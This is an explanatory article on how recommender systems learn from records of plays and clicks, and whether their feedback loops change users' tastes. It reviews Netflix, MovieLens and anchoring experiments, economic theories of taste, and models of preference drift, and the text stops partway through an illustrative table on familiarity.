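# How recommender systems change the tastes they are trained to satisfy

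## How a recommender learns from what people choose

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, using records of what people played, bought, skipped or clicked on before. Netflix uses one to fill its home page, and music services, shops and social networks use them to pick songs, products and posts from catalogues too large to browse. The methods have changed a good deal since the early 2000s, but they still depend on these records.

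A listener, Maya, plays three bossa nova tracks while cooking for friends. The next week her music app shows her a row of bossa nova. She plays some of it, and the week after that the app shows her more. A year later, bossa nova makes up half of her listening, and she says she loves it. Taste here means how much a person would enjoy an item at a given time if she knew about it and could have it. The app may have found a taste Maya already had, if she would have enjoyed bossa nova all along but had rarely come across it. It may have changed her taste, if a year of hearing bossa nova made her like it more. Or she may like it no more than she did before, and just play whatever is at the top of the screen. Her listening record looks the same in all three cases because of how the record is produced.

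### From catalogue to screen

Running a service's most elaborate model on every item for every visitor would take too much computation, so most systems narrow the catalogue in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the usual stages. A fast, rough method first retrieves a small set of candidates from a catalogue that may contain billions of items. A slower model then scores each candidate by predicted engagement, such as the chance of a click or the time a person will spend. A last pass adjusts the order for other aims, such as variety, fairness or revenue.

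X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published the code behind its "For You" feed, which follows much the same plan. The system gathers candidate posts from the accounts a person follows and from a machine-learned search across everyone else's posts, and a single model ranks them all. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, before gathering candidates the system fetches the person's recent likes, replies and reposts to help choose what to show.

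An engagement signal is a recorded action, such as a play, click, skip or thumbs-up, that a recommender treats as evidence of what a person likes. Someone has to decide how much each action counts in the reward function, which is the rule that scores outcomes. Engineers then train the system to get high scores. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a listener has a 40% chance of playing one song and a 2% chance of giving it a thumbs-up, while for another song the chances are 30% and 10%. If a play earns one point and a thumbs-up earns nothing, the first song ranks higher, with an expected score of 0.40 against 0.30. If a thumbs-up earns three additional points, the second song ranks higher, with 0.60 against 0.46, even though the listener hasn't changed.

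Real services often adjust these weights. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on Netflix subscribers, lists the reweighting of plays, play duration and thumbs among the routine changes that the company's engineers made over two months in 2025. According to the paper, Netflix uses these signals as proxies for whether members keep their subscriptions in the long run. A play is therefore an imperfect measure of enjoyment, which is itself an imperfect measure of whether a member will stay subscribed.

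How the recommendations are displayed also matters. On Netflix, one algorithm selects and orders the rows of the home page, and others order the titles within each row. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, count about 7,000 titles available to American subscribers. Yet the vast majority of viewing that comes from recommendations starts with the first ten titles in the top ten rows, which are 100 titles, or about one in seventy of those available.

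The system logs what the person played from the page, for how long, and what she passed over. Engineers periodically retrain the models on the enlarged log, and the new models are used to select the next pages. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect choices and those choices become training data for later recommendations.

The separate stages may not last. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from a large industrial platform, describes a model that combines retrieval and two rounds of ranking in one transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. Each item has a three-part code, and the model retrieves items by generating their codes, much as a chatbot generates words, instead of scoring a fixed list of candidates. The merged system still follows the same loop of predicting, showing, recording and retraining.

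### Predicting from other people's records

Collaborative filtering, the classic method, predicts what a person will do from the behaviour of people who made similar choices in the past. It can predict, for example, that Maya will play a song she has never heard. A toy case with three listeners and four songs is enough to show how it works.

| Listener | Song A (bossa nova) | Song B (folk) | Song C (bossa nova) | Song D (metal) |
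|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | played | played | – | – |
| Jonas | played | played | played | – |
| Priya | – | played | – | played |

Maya has two songs in common with Jonas and one with Priya. Each of them votes for the songs they have played that Maya has not, and each vote is worth the number of songs the voter shares with her. Song C gets two points from Jonas and Song D gets one from Priya, so the system shows Maya Song C. The calculation does not use the genre labels, which are included only to help the reader.

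When Maya plays the recommended Song C, her row becomes identical to Jonas's, and songs he plays later score three points for her instead of two. If the app had shown her Song D instead and she had played it out of curiosity, she would share two songs with Jonas and two with Priya, and metal would score as high as bossa nova for her next page. Her initial tastes are the same in both cases, but one early recommendation changes whom she resembles in the data.

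Working systems replace the vote with a more compact model. Matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years ago, gives each person and each title a short list of numbers, fitted to the record of who watched what. To predict how well a title suits a person, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Titles that attract the same viewers end up with similar numbers. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the viewing of two million American subscribers, without giving it any information about genre. The titles with numbers closest to those of the dating show *Love Is Blind* were its British edition and *Married at First Sight*, while action films had very different numbers.

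Unlike the older method, their model stores no fixed list of numbers for each viewer. It computes the list afresh from the sequence of titles the person has watched, so Maya's estimated preferences can change as her history grows. This is sensible, since people do change, and it saves a great deal of computing. But anything that influenced her history also influences the estimate. If a year of recommendations put bossa nova into Maya's record, a model of this type will represent her as a bossa nova listener, and it has no separate description of her to check that against.

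### Why the log is not a survey of tastes

The log records what people chose, not what they would say if they heard every song and were asked about each one. People can choose only from what they notice, and the system determined much of what they noticed. The dash beside Maya's name under Song D might mean that she dislikes metal, or that nobody ever showed her the song.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the feedback loop using shopping records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Each time a simulated person picks an item, she takes it from the recommended list with a fixed probability. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of items she is aware of. The researchers assume that 40% of this set is items popular among everyone, 40% is items from her own past and 20% is random items new to her. They refresh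 the set every time they retrain the recommender. What is popular and what is in her past both partly depend on earlier recommendations, so the recommender also influences the choices she makes for herself. Removing every play that began with a recommendation would therefore not leave a record of pure taste.

Could a careful analyst subtract the system's influence? Zielnicki and colleagues try. In their model the pull of a title on a person on a given day is

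pull = match + bonus (if recommended) + chance

where the match comes from the multiplied lists of numbers and the bonus is the extra push that a title gets from its place on the page. The bonus covers both the fact that the person now knows the title exists and the hint that it might suit her. The trouble is that the system recommends titles to the people it already predicts will like them. Match and bonus therefore rise and fall together, and a log full of well-aimed recommendations cannot say which of them did the work.

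The estimate is still possible because the system deliberately adds some randomness. A recommender that always shows the items with the highest predicted engagement never learns about the ones it ranks low. Designers therefore make it occasionally show less certain items, giving up a little expected engagement to collect that missing data. Netflix's system does this, and the resulting random variation in who saw what lets the researchers separate how much viewing comes from a title being recommended and how much from its match with the viewer's taste. They also checked the model against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million subscribers each, in which they showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of where viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model describes what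 people watch over a few weeks, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether their tastes changed.

Exploration is limited, though, so the log still contains far more data on popular titles than on obscure ones. Recommenders trained on such data tend to recommend popular titles too often, which researchers call popularity bias. Aridor and colleagues describe it as a fallback in which the system shows someone a hit when it has only weak evidence that she would love a lesser-known title. She may well watch the hit, which adds to the evidence for recommending it.

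### How much viewing the loop touches

Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than 97 billion hours of viewing between January and June, the most in any half-year so far. Aridor and colleagues attribute about 80% of Netflix viewing hours to recommendations, which would be about 78 billion hours. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure comes from a 2015 paper by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt.

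Most people who sit down to watch something will find something, so the fact that 80% of viewing starts from a recommendation doesn't mean that 80% would vanish without good recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, used their model to estimate what would happen if Netflix swapped its current system for a cruder one. They measured engagement by whether a person watches anything on a given day.

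| Replacement for the current system | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% |

Even if Netflix filled its rows with random titles, then, engagement would fall by about a sixth, not four-fifths. Recommendations affect what people watch much more than whether they watch. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it.

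The same researchers come close to answering the question about Maya, at least for the 35 days of viewing they studied. They compared the people to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user who does not get the recommendation, and asked why the first group is so much more likely to watch. About 51% of the difference arose because these people were more likely to watch the title even without a recommendation. Another 42% arose because a recommendation has a bigger effect on them than on the average user. Only 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, since even tripling a tiny chance of watching leaves it small. On these figures, the system seems to find tastes much more than it creates them. But the figures take each person's viewing history as given, and that history already reflects years of recommendations. If recommendations slowly changed a person's tastes,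 this breakdown would count the new tastes as ones she had all along.

### Rules about what may appear at all

What people see depends on a system's predictions and also on which items the company allows it to recommend. On 11 August 2026, Spotify said that it would start to label artist profiles created by artificial intelligence (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). By default, the service leaves these "AI Personas" out of all editorial and algorithmic recommendations, though listeners who follow such profiles can still get their music recommended. The badge concerns the artist's public identity, meaning the name and pictures, and not how the music was made. By 20 October, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026), Spotify had badged thousands of profiles and removed more than 50 million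 tracks that it classed as slop or spam from recommendations.

Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that listeners can already reject bad songs by skipping them, and the algorithm can then stop recommending those songs, whether a person or an AI made them. The objection has some force, because a track that hardly anyone hears collects too few skips and plays to show whether people like it. But Spotify's stated reason for the rule is that listeners dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is not one, and listeners cannot skip a track for being AI-made if they do not know that it is. Either way, the Spotify logs used to train future models will contain few plays of AI Personas by people who do not follow them, and this will be due to company policy as much as to listeners' tastes.

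Maya's record therefore reflects her tastes, other people's records, a reward function, the page layout and eligibility rules, and the next model will learn from all of it as though it were evidence about her. What happens to the learning target if the system's recommendations help change the tastes it is supposed to predict? And what happens to variety across a population when the same loop runs for hundreds of millions of people at once, each partly predicted from the others?

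## Changed taste and changed choice

Jonas mostly plays folk and bossa nova and has hardly ever played jazz. One day he finds a row of jazz on the home page of his music app, and by the end of the year he plays jazz most evenings. Suppose he would not have started without the row. Then the recommendation changed what he chose, but it may not have changed his taste, because a recommendation can affect a choice in at least four ways, and some of them don't change taste.

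### Four ways to start playing jazz

The row may just have made jazz easier to find. In that case, Jonas would have enjoyed these records a year ago, but they were buried in a catalogue of millions and he never went looking. To check this, the app could show him the same records without any endorsement, for instance in a shuffled list of albums. If the row only made the records easier to find, he will play them about as often from the list, and his jazz listening should drop back if the app removes the row without replacing it.

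The row may also have given him information. Perhaps Jonas thought jazz meant long saxophone solos, and seeing "Picked for you" over a quiet piano trio suggested otherwise. In that case his expectation changed. He should give different answers before and after the recommendation if asked how much he expects to enjoy the trio, but he should enjoy the record exactly as much as if he had found it with no label. Once Jonas knows that he likes piano trios, he can go on playing them for years after the row has gone, so a lasting new habit doesn't prove that his taste changed.

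Familiarity, meaning past exposure to an item or a style, can also change what Jonas chooses, whether or not it changes his taste. After thirty evenings he recognises the tunes and the players' names. A record he knows is an easy pick when he is tired, even if he enjoys it no more than he did at first. But hearing it often may also make him enjoy it more, which would be a change in taste. To test this, a researcher could take two records that are new to him and equally likely to suit him, play him one of them ten times over a month, and then have him rate both and choose between them. If he picks the one he knows but rates them the same, familiarity has changed only his choice.

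Finally, the recommendation may have changed what Jonas enjoys. In that case, a record that would have bored him in January now pleases him, even though he knows no more about it and can't find it any more easily. This can't be tested on Jonas alone. Researchers would give the jazz row to a random half of a group of similar listeners, remove it, wait some months, and then play everyone the same unfamiliar jazz without names or labels. If the half that had the row enjoys the music more, that is a preference shift, meaning a change in people's tastes rather than in what they are offered or know about.

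Research on shopping has concentrated on how recommenders help people find products and learn about them. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products*, ran a randomized field experiment on a collaborative filtering recommender to find out whether its benefits came from showing shoppers products they valued more, making the website easier to navigate, or giving them more product information. Each of these could help shoppers even if their tastes never changed.

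### Can tastes stay fixed while experience grows?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They read the Latin proverb in their title to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones. On this view, we can explain Jonas's behaviour without saying that his tastes changed.

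Music was their first example, because the economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replaced the growing taste with a growing skill. In their model, a person doesn't want music as such. He wants "music appreciation", which he produces himself out of time and skill:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Here U is his utility, M is music appreciation, Z is everything else he enjoys, t is the time he gives to music and S is his stock of "music capital", the training and experience that help him appreciate music. Past appreciation and education both add to S. The function U never changes, but as S grows, each unit of appreciation takes him less time. He then consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more of anything that gets cheaper.

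Suppose appreciation equals hours times skill, and an hour of Jonas's time is worth $20. With a skill of 1, a unit of appreciation costs him $20, and he listens for four hours a week and gets four units. A year later his skill is 2 and a unit costs $10. (Stigler and Becker also subtract the value of the skill that today's listening builds for later, which makes music cheaper still for the young.) If he now wants twelve units a week, he will listen for six hours. But if he wants only six, he will listen for three hours, one less than before, even though his appreciation of jazz has risen from four units to six.

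Stigler and Becker treat harmful addiction as the same process in reverse, with heroin as the example. Use depletes the stock of capital, so each dose yields less euphoria. If Jonas had a habit of that kind and his skill fell from 1 to 0.5, he might settle for three units of enjoyment instead of four and spend six hours instead of four to get them. Stigler and Becker were not writing about recommenders, but this matters to anyone who trains one on listening time, because the log would contain the same six hours a week for the Jonas who gets three times as much from his listening and for the Jonas who gets a quarter less.

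Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis does not permit direct proof, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. *Demand*, a survey of research in cultural economics, cites Italian data that fit the skill story. People who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians keep to popular music. But this could also be because people with broad tastes are more likely to take up an instrument. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) widened the approach to two stocks, a personal one built from past experience and a social one built from other people's influence, and applied them to advertising, peer pressure and habit.

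A common complaint is that this theory is true only by definition. Most people would say that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now has had a change in taste. An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence" by relabelling each one as a change in consumption capital. The dispute is therefore partly about words. Here taste means enjoyment at a given time, so Jonas's taste for jazz changes when his music capital grows, whether or not his underlying utility function changes.

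For a recommender the choice of words makes little difference. Write the enjoyment that Jonas would get from a record x at time t as

enjoyment = U(x, Sₜ)

In Stigler and Becker's account, U is fixed and S changes, while in the everyday account there is no S and U itself changes. The system observes only what Jonas played. The enjoyment it has to estimate drifts in either case, so a model fitted to his listening last year is equally out of date under both accounts. If recommendations affect what he plays, and what he plays affects S, then the system helps change the enjoyment it estimates.

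If the target is Jonas's choices, the target moves even when his taste doesn't, because his choices change as soon as he finds jazz or learns that he might like it. Stigler and Becker's version does help suggest what to model. If the link between experience and enjoyment is steady, a system could try to learn that link instead of relearning preferences each time they change. Zielnicki and colleagues' Netflix model does something close to this by allowing for "state dependence", meaning that what a person has already watched affects what she wants to watch next. But such a model describes choices, and it can't by itself separate enjoyment from information or habit.

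### Asking people before they choose

The most direct attempt to separate finding from informing was a field experiment that Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran on MovieLens and describe in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. It ran from March to October 2021, with 1,006 users in the main analysis. A University of Minnesota research group runs MovieLens, a free, non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Users rate films they have seen, and the top of the home page shows each user eight "top picks", with a prediction of the rating they would give each one.

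For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings, ranked them and divided the list into consecutive groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. Each user thus had three sets of 250 films that should have suited her equally well. Only films from the recommendation set could appear among her top picks.

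The exposure-only set came from a survey given to users when they returned to the site. Users saw the posters and titles of ten films and reported whether they had seen each one. For films they hadn't seen, they gave the rating they expected to give and how certain they were. The survey brought the films to mind without recommending them or showing their predicted ratings, so the researchers could compare films that a user had only been reminded of with films that the site had also recommended. They asked about some films both before and after recommending them, to see whether users' expectations changed.

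Among trios in which at least one film had come up in the survey or the top picks, users watched about 1.2% of the control films. By the researchers' stricter measure of watching, which relied on users' reports of when they had seen a film, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation a further 1.8, bringing the share of recommended films watched to roughly 3.2%. The split between exposure and recommendation is less certain than their combined effect. When the researchers counted any film that a user rated during the study, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3. The effect of exposure may look larger by this measure because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long before. By both measures, recommending a film had a larger effect than bringing it to mind.

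Information seems to explain little of the extra effect. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film if they expected to rate it one star higher on a five-star scale, and two to three points less likely to watch it if they were completely uncertain about it rather than completely certain. But recommendations had no detectable average effect on either expected ratings or certainty. They changed beliefs only slightly, and only when users had been very unsure to begin with. For a user at maximum uncertainty, a recommendation lowered uncertainty by an estimated 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved her expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction.

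If the links between beliefs and watching are causal, changes of that size would raise the chance of watching by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect to be explained is more than ten times as large. Aridor and colleagues give one good reason for the gap. They could ask users again only about films those users had not yet watched, so the comparison left out the people whom a recommendation had persuaded most. Convenience and repetition may also explain some of what looks like the effect of information. The top picks sat on the home page, could come back on later visits, and let users open a page with a synopsis and trailer, whereas a film in the survey had nothing to click on.

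The clicks are better evidence for the informational account. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while exposure alone made no difference. Users who opened the page became more certain, and their expected ratings moved about 0.19 stars towards the prediction. Because users chose which pages to open, these changes are only correlated with opening the page. A new version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), concludes that information has a stronger influence than bringing a film to mind, particularly among less experienced users.

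Users were also more certain about unseen films that resembled films they had already watched. Recommendations alone did not make them more certain about similar films. If music works the same way, Jonas would learn something about dozens of other jazz records by playing one. He could explore the whole genre with growing confidence without his taste changing, and his log would look like that of someone who was coming to love jazz.

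The experiment does not show whether anyone's taste changed. Its main outcome is whether people watched a film, which most people do once. The researchers did not stop the recommendations and then follow users to see whether any effect remained. Their theory also assumes that each film has a fixed quality for each person, who gradually discovers it, so the analysis would treat a real change in what someone enjoys as learning. The participants were volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, probably the people whose tastes in film are hardest to change. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) has since made public users' expectations about films and logs of the recommendations each user saw, so others can study how beliefs form before a choice.

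### Ratings that follow the prediction

An older set of experiments comes closer to measuring enjoyment, because the researchers asked people to judge things they had already seen. In *Is seeing believing* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues used an earlier version of MovieLens to show people a predicted rating next to a film and ask for their own. The researchers had randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone. People's ratings shifted toward the displayed number whether or not it was accurate, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

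Sami (2009) reports in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a set of lecture notes on recommender systems, that users who rated a film again were consistent with their first rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the site displayed an accurate prediction. Sami also notes that manipulation can partly sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that Jonas would give a record three stars, but the app displays a prediction of four and he gives it 3.3. The engineers measure an error of 0.7 when the real error was 1, and the 3.3 goes into the data that will train the next model. However, Cosley and colleagues found that users could often tell when the system was manipulating predictions.

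Imperfect memory might explain much of this, since someone who saw a film years ago could reasonably use the prediction as a hint about what she had thought of it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, which reduced the memory problem. The ratings still shifted towards the displayed predictions.

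Later work by the same group suggests that at least part of the effect lies in how people report their enjoyment, rather than in how much they enjoy the programmes. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* varied how the prediction looked on the screen. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, though no design removed it. The paper identifies "scale compatibility", the match between the scale of the prediction and the scale of the answer, as one cause. A person who has just read "4.5" can easily reuse that number when asked for a rating out of five. It is hard to see why she would enjoy the programme less if the same prediction were shown as a picture.

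These follow-ups repeat the basic result, but they come from the team that ran the 2013 study. The closest independent evidence is about other people's votes, not personal predictions. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a large randomized experiment on a social news site. An artificial positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely, while users tended to correct artificial negative votes. So displayed opinions affect ratings outside the laboratory too, and they raise ratings more easily than they lower them. Anchored star ratings matter less than they did in 2003 for services that now learn mainly from plays and viewing time, but they are still a reason not to treat a rating as a direct measure of taste.

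### What would establish a preference shift

To show that the jazz row changed Jonas's taste, researchers would need three things that his play history doesn't contain. Exposure has to be random, because otherwise the app may have shown jazz to people who were about to discover it anyway. The effect has to outlast the recommendation, or he may just have been playing what was convenient. And the researchers have to measure his choices or enjoyment outside the feed, where the app isn't arranging the options, for example by looking at which albums he buys or how he rates music that someone else has picked.

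Enjoyment is the better measure of the two. Jonas might buy jazz records a year later because he remembers what he learned about piano trios, which would meet all three conditions even if his taste had not changed. If he and a comparison group hear the same unfamiliar music and he enjoys it more than they do, remembered information is a much less likely explanation.

| Study | Random exposure | Outlasts the recommendation | Measured outside the feed |
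|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, MovieLens | Yes, film by film | Not tested | Partly: people watched films elsewhere but reported it on the site |
| Cosley and colleagues | Yes, for the displayed prediction | No: people rated with the prediction in view | No |
| Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013 | Yes, in a laboratory | No: ratings came right after viewing | Partly: enjoyment of a whole programme, but with a prediction on display |
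| Muchnik and colleagues | Yes, for an artificial vote | Not tested within a person | No |
| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix | Partly | Not tested | No |

The entry for Netflix is "partly" because the main estimates assume that exposure is effectively random once the model has accounted for what Netflix knows about the viewer and the title. A separate randomized experiment in the same study does not depend on that assumption. The larger experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users, by Aridor and colleagues, tests how better recommendations change what people watch, so it also concerns choices. Some experiments on streaming services have followed people after the recommendations stopped, and these come closer to showing whether tastes changed than anything in the table.

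MovieLens would be a good place to go further because it already scores films on 1,128 descriptive tags, which let researchers measure how alike two films are. They could fill the top picks of a random group of users with film noir for a few months, return to normal recommendations, and half a year later ask how much those users and everyone else enjoy noirs that none of them had seen. The researchers would have to choose the films for this test, since people who pick their own noirs will mostly pick ones they expect to like.

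## How repeated exposure alters one person's taste

Repeated exposure might change what people enjoy, but an early change wouldn't show what further exposure would do. Someone who hears bossa nova every day for a second year may love it more than ever or be sick of it. Researchers have modelled both possibilities. In some models, people keep growing fonder of whatever the system shows them. In others, they first learn to appreciate a style through exposure, then tire of it. Almost all of this work is mathematics and simulation, so its conclusions apply to real people only if their tastes change in the way the modellers assume.

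### Growing to like what the system shows

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste as an arrow, p, whose direction stands for what she likes, such as slow or acoustic music. Each item has an arrow too, q, and every arrow has length one. Multiplying the two together, as in matrix factorization, gives how much she likes the item. The answer, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the system recommends an item, her taste changes in two steps:

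p′ = p + η(p·q)q

new p = p′ ÷ (length of p′)

The first step adds some of the item's arrow to her taste arrow, in proportion to how much she already likes the item. The step size η sets how impressionable she is. The second step rescales her taste arrow to length one, so the update changes only its direction.

Suppose Maya's taste is at 45 degrees to bossa nova and η is 0.5. If bossa nova is (1, 0), her taste is (0.71, 0.71) and her alignment with bossa nova is 0.71. The first step adds 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35, to the first number and gives (1.06, 0.71). Dividing that by its length, 1.27, gives (0.83, 0.55), so her alignment is now 0.83. A second recommendation raises it to 0.91, and after five it is 0.99. (The proof in the paper gives the same figures, but the formula in the paper's first proposition has an error in the exponent and would give 0.77 after one step.) Nobody's taste changes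 this fast, but with a smaller η it would follow the same path in more steps.

Suppose metal's arrow points away from her taste, with an alignment of −0.71. Because p·q is negative, the rule subtracts some of that arrow instead of adding it, and her alignment with metal falls to −0.83. If the system keeps playing metal, she ends up disliking it as much as the model allows. An item at right angles to her taste doesn't change it.

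Dean and Morgenstern took this rule from research on political opinion, where it represents biased assimilation, in which people who agree with an argument move closer to it and people who disagree move further away. This is plausible for arguments, since someone who rejects one may think of new objections to it, but it is less obvious for music. A listener who dislikes metal might dislike it more with each song, or she might get used to the sound.

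*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) acknowledges that, even for opinions, the idea that distant views repel people is contested. In its simulations, a feed that ignores people's opinions brings a divided population together if exposure only attracts them, but drives them as far apart as the model permits if distant views repel them.

Dean and Morgenstern's rule also makes high ratings suspiciously easy to get. If Maya barely likes polka, with an alignment of 0.1, eight polkas in a row raise her alignment to 0.93 at the same step size. To get high ratings from her, a recommender therefore only needs to find one thing she slightly likes and repeat it. A prediction that she will love the next polka would have been wrong at the start but is correct by the end.

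Under the same rule, a system could also keep Maya's taste close to where it started. If folk is at (0, 1), her original taste lies halfway between folk and bossa nova. One bossa nova track turns her taste towards bossa nova, and one folk track then turns it back to exactly 45 degrees. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that, given a varied enough catalogue and a person's initial taste, a system can choose a mix of items that keeps that taste roughly where it was. They also give conditions under which the system can infer the initial taste from the person's reactions, even though each recommendation used to learn the taste also changes it.

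### When the system learns as the person changes

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a recommender that updates its estimates as the person's taste drifts. It gives each item a score, converts the score into a predicted chance that she will like the item, and mostly recommends items with high scores. The main assumption concerns her real chance of liking an item:

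real chance = predicted chance + γ · a · r(s)

r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here s is the item's score and γ is how sensitive she is to influence. The factor a keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r has the same sign as the score. It is strongest at a score of about 0.7 and then fades, because someone with a firm opinion is unlikely to change it much.

For a song with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that Maya will like it, but if γ is 0.2, the real chance is about 69%. Her feedback is better than predicted, so the system raises the score. At the higher score, the real chance is still above the prediction, so the system raises the score again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the catalogue, the process has only one resting point, where the person has no preferences at all. Anyone who starts with a preference moves away from that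 point, and the system's arrow for her grows longer at every step. Her likes and dislikes become more extreme, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model the arrow turns towards the item.

Jiang and colleagues (2019) had already studied "degenerate feedback loops", in which a person's interest in an item can drift without limit from where it began. Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model has no systematic way of choosing recommendations and assumes that every item comes up infinitely often. It also treats items as unrelated, so liking one samba track gives no information about whether the person will like another, although collaborative filtering depends on such connections. Their model drops both simplifications and still produces runaway preferences.

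However, the runaway depends on the drift assumption, which is a strong one. In this model, Maya's real liking is always the system's prediction plus a little more in the same direction, so she has no taste of her own to pull her back when the prediction is wrong.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a large experiment at Facebook, in which showing people fewer potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2%. This is evidence that a company can cut back on such videos without losing engagement. It is weak evidence of drift, because people who had disliked the videos all along would respond in the same way.

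Simulation software often builds in the same assumption. *OpenIIR* (2026), a platform for testing ranking systems, gives each simulated user a list of interests, typically in 8 to 16 topics, and adjusts the list after every exposure. This works for comparing how much different rankers change the interests of easily influenced users, but it can't show whether real people are easily influenced, because the programmer decided in advance that the simulated users would be.

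### Appreciation, then boredom

These models do not account for boredom. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge this and cite evidence that people quickly grow bored with very similar recommendations. They note that boredom creates a negative feedback loop, the opposite of the one they study.

Economists approached the subject by studying habits. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the idea of consumption capital, the stock of past experience that Stigler and Becker had used to explain a growing love of music. The stock grows with use and shrinks with disuse, and the larger it is, the more a person wants to consume. Becker and Murphy's consumer also looks ahead, so she may sit through an opera she barely enjoys because she expects it to make later operas better. When the stock raises her future enjoyment, they call the habit a beneficial addiction. Knight, in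 *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, objects that this account treats more familiarity as always better, which is untrue of any song that people have heard too many times.

Psychologists have evidence that repeated exposure can make people like something more or less. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. People rated the ones they had seen more often more favourably, although nothing pleasant had accompanied them, a result known as the mere exposure effect. In 1970 Daniel Berlyne reported that simple patterns became less pleasant with repetition, while complex ones declined less or became more pleasant. Berlyne explained this as the result of two opposing processes, one that makes a new thing more agreeable as it becomes familiar and one that makes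 it tedious. Together they produce an inverted U, in which pleasure rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls.

*Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on repeated music listening, cites a review of more than a century of research on musical preference. Chmiel and Schubert, who wrote the review, judged 50 of 57 studies compatible with the inverted U, but they included studies that matched only one side of the curve, where liking only rose or only fell. The studies in which liking only rose fit Dean and Morgenstern's rule just as well.

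People's choices are further evidence, though they may not match what people enjoy. In an online experiment, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users in every experimental group preferred to click on articles that repeated what they had already seen. Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a huge archive of fan fiction. Readers overwhelmingly chose the familiar, which contradicts the common view that audiences seek a balance of old and new. Yet according to Ars Technica, they reported enjoying novelty more.

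Neither finding refutes the inverted U, since neither study measured how much the same person liked a style as her exposure to it increased. But if what people choose differs from what they enjoy in this way, a recommender that learns from clicks will overestimate how much they like familiar things, even before they get bored.

### Knight's model of short-sighted curation

Knight, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, published a model in 2026 that combines the inverted U, in which liking rises and then falls with familiarity, with a curator choosing what to show. The curator aims for engagement, which depends on how good an item is and how familiar the listener is with its style. Knight shows that this can go wrong if the curator accounts for familiarity perfectly but judges results too soon, or if it doesn't account for familiarity at all.

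A simple curve of the right shape makes both problems easier to follow. It is an illustration, not Knight's own formula:

enjoyment = k(10 − k)

where k is familiarity. Suppose Maya's familiarity with bossa nova is 4, so a month of it gives her 24 units of enjoyment. Her familiarity with fado, a Portuguese style that she has heard once or twice, is 1, and a month of it gives her 9. The system compares the two and drops fado, even though at a familiarity of 5 fado would give her 25.

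To estimate how long a test would have to run to detect this, we can assume that each month of listening to a style adds one unit of familiarity and that none of it fades. If she is played only one style, the totals are as follows.

| Length of test | Total enjoyment from bossa nova | Total enjoyment from fado |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 9 |
| 3 months | 73 | 46 |
| 5 months | 110 | 95 |
| 6 months | 119 | 119 |
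| 7 months | 119 | 140 |

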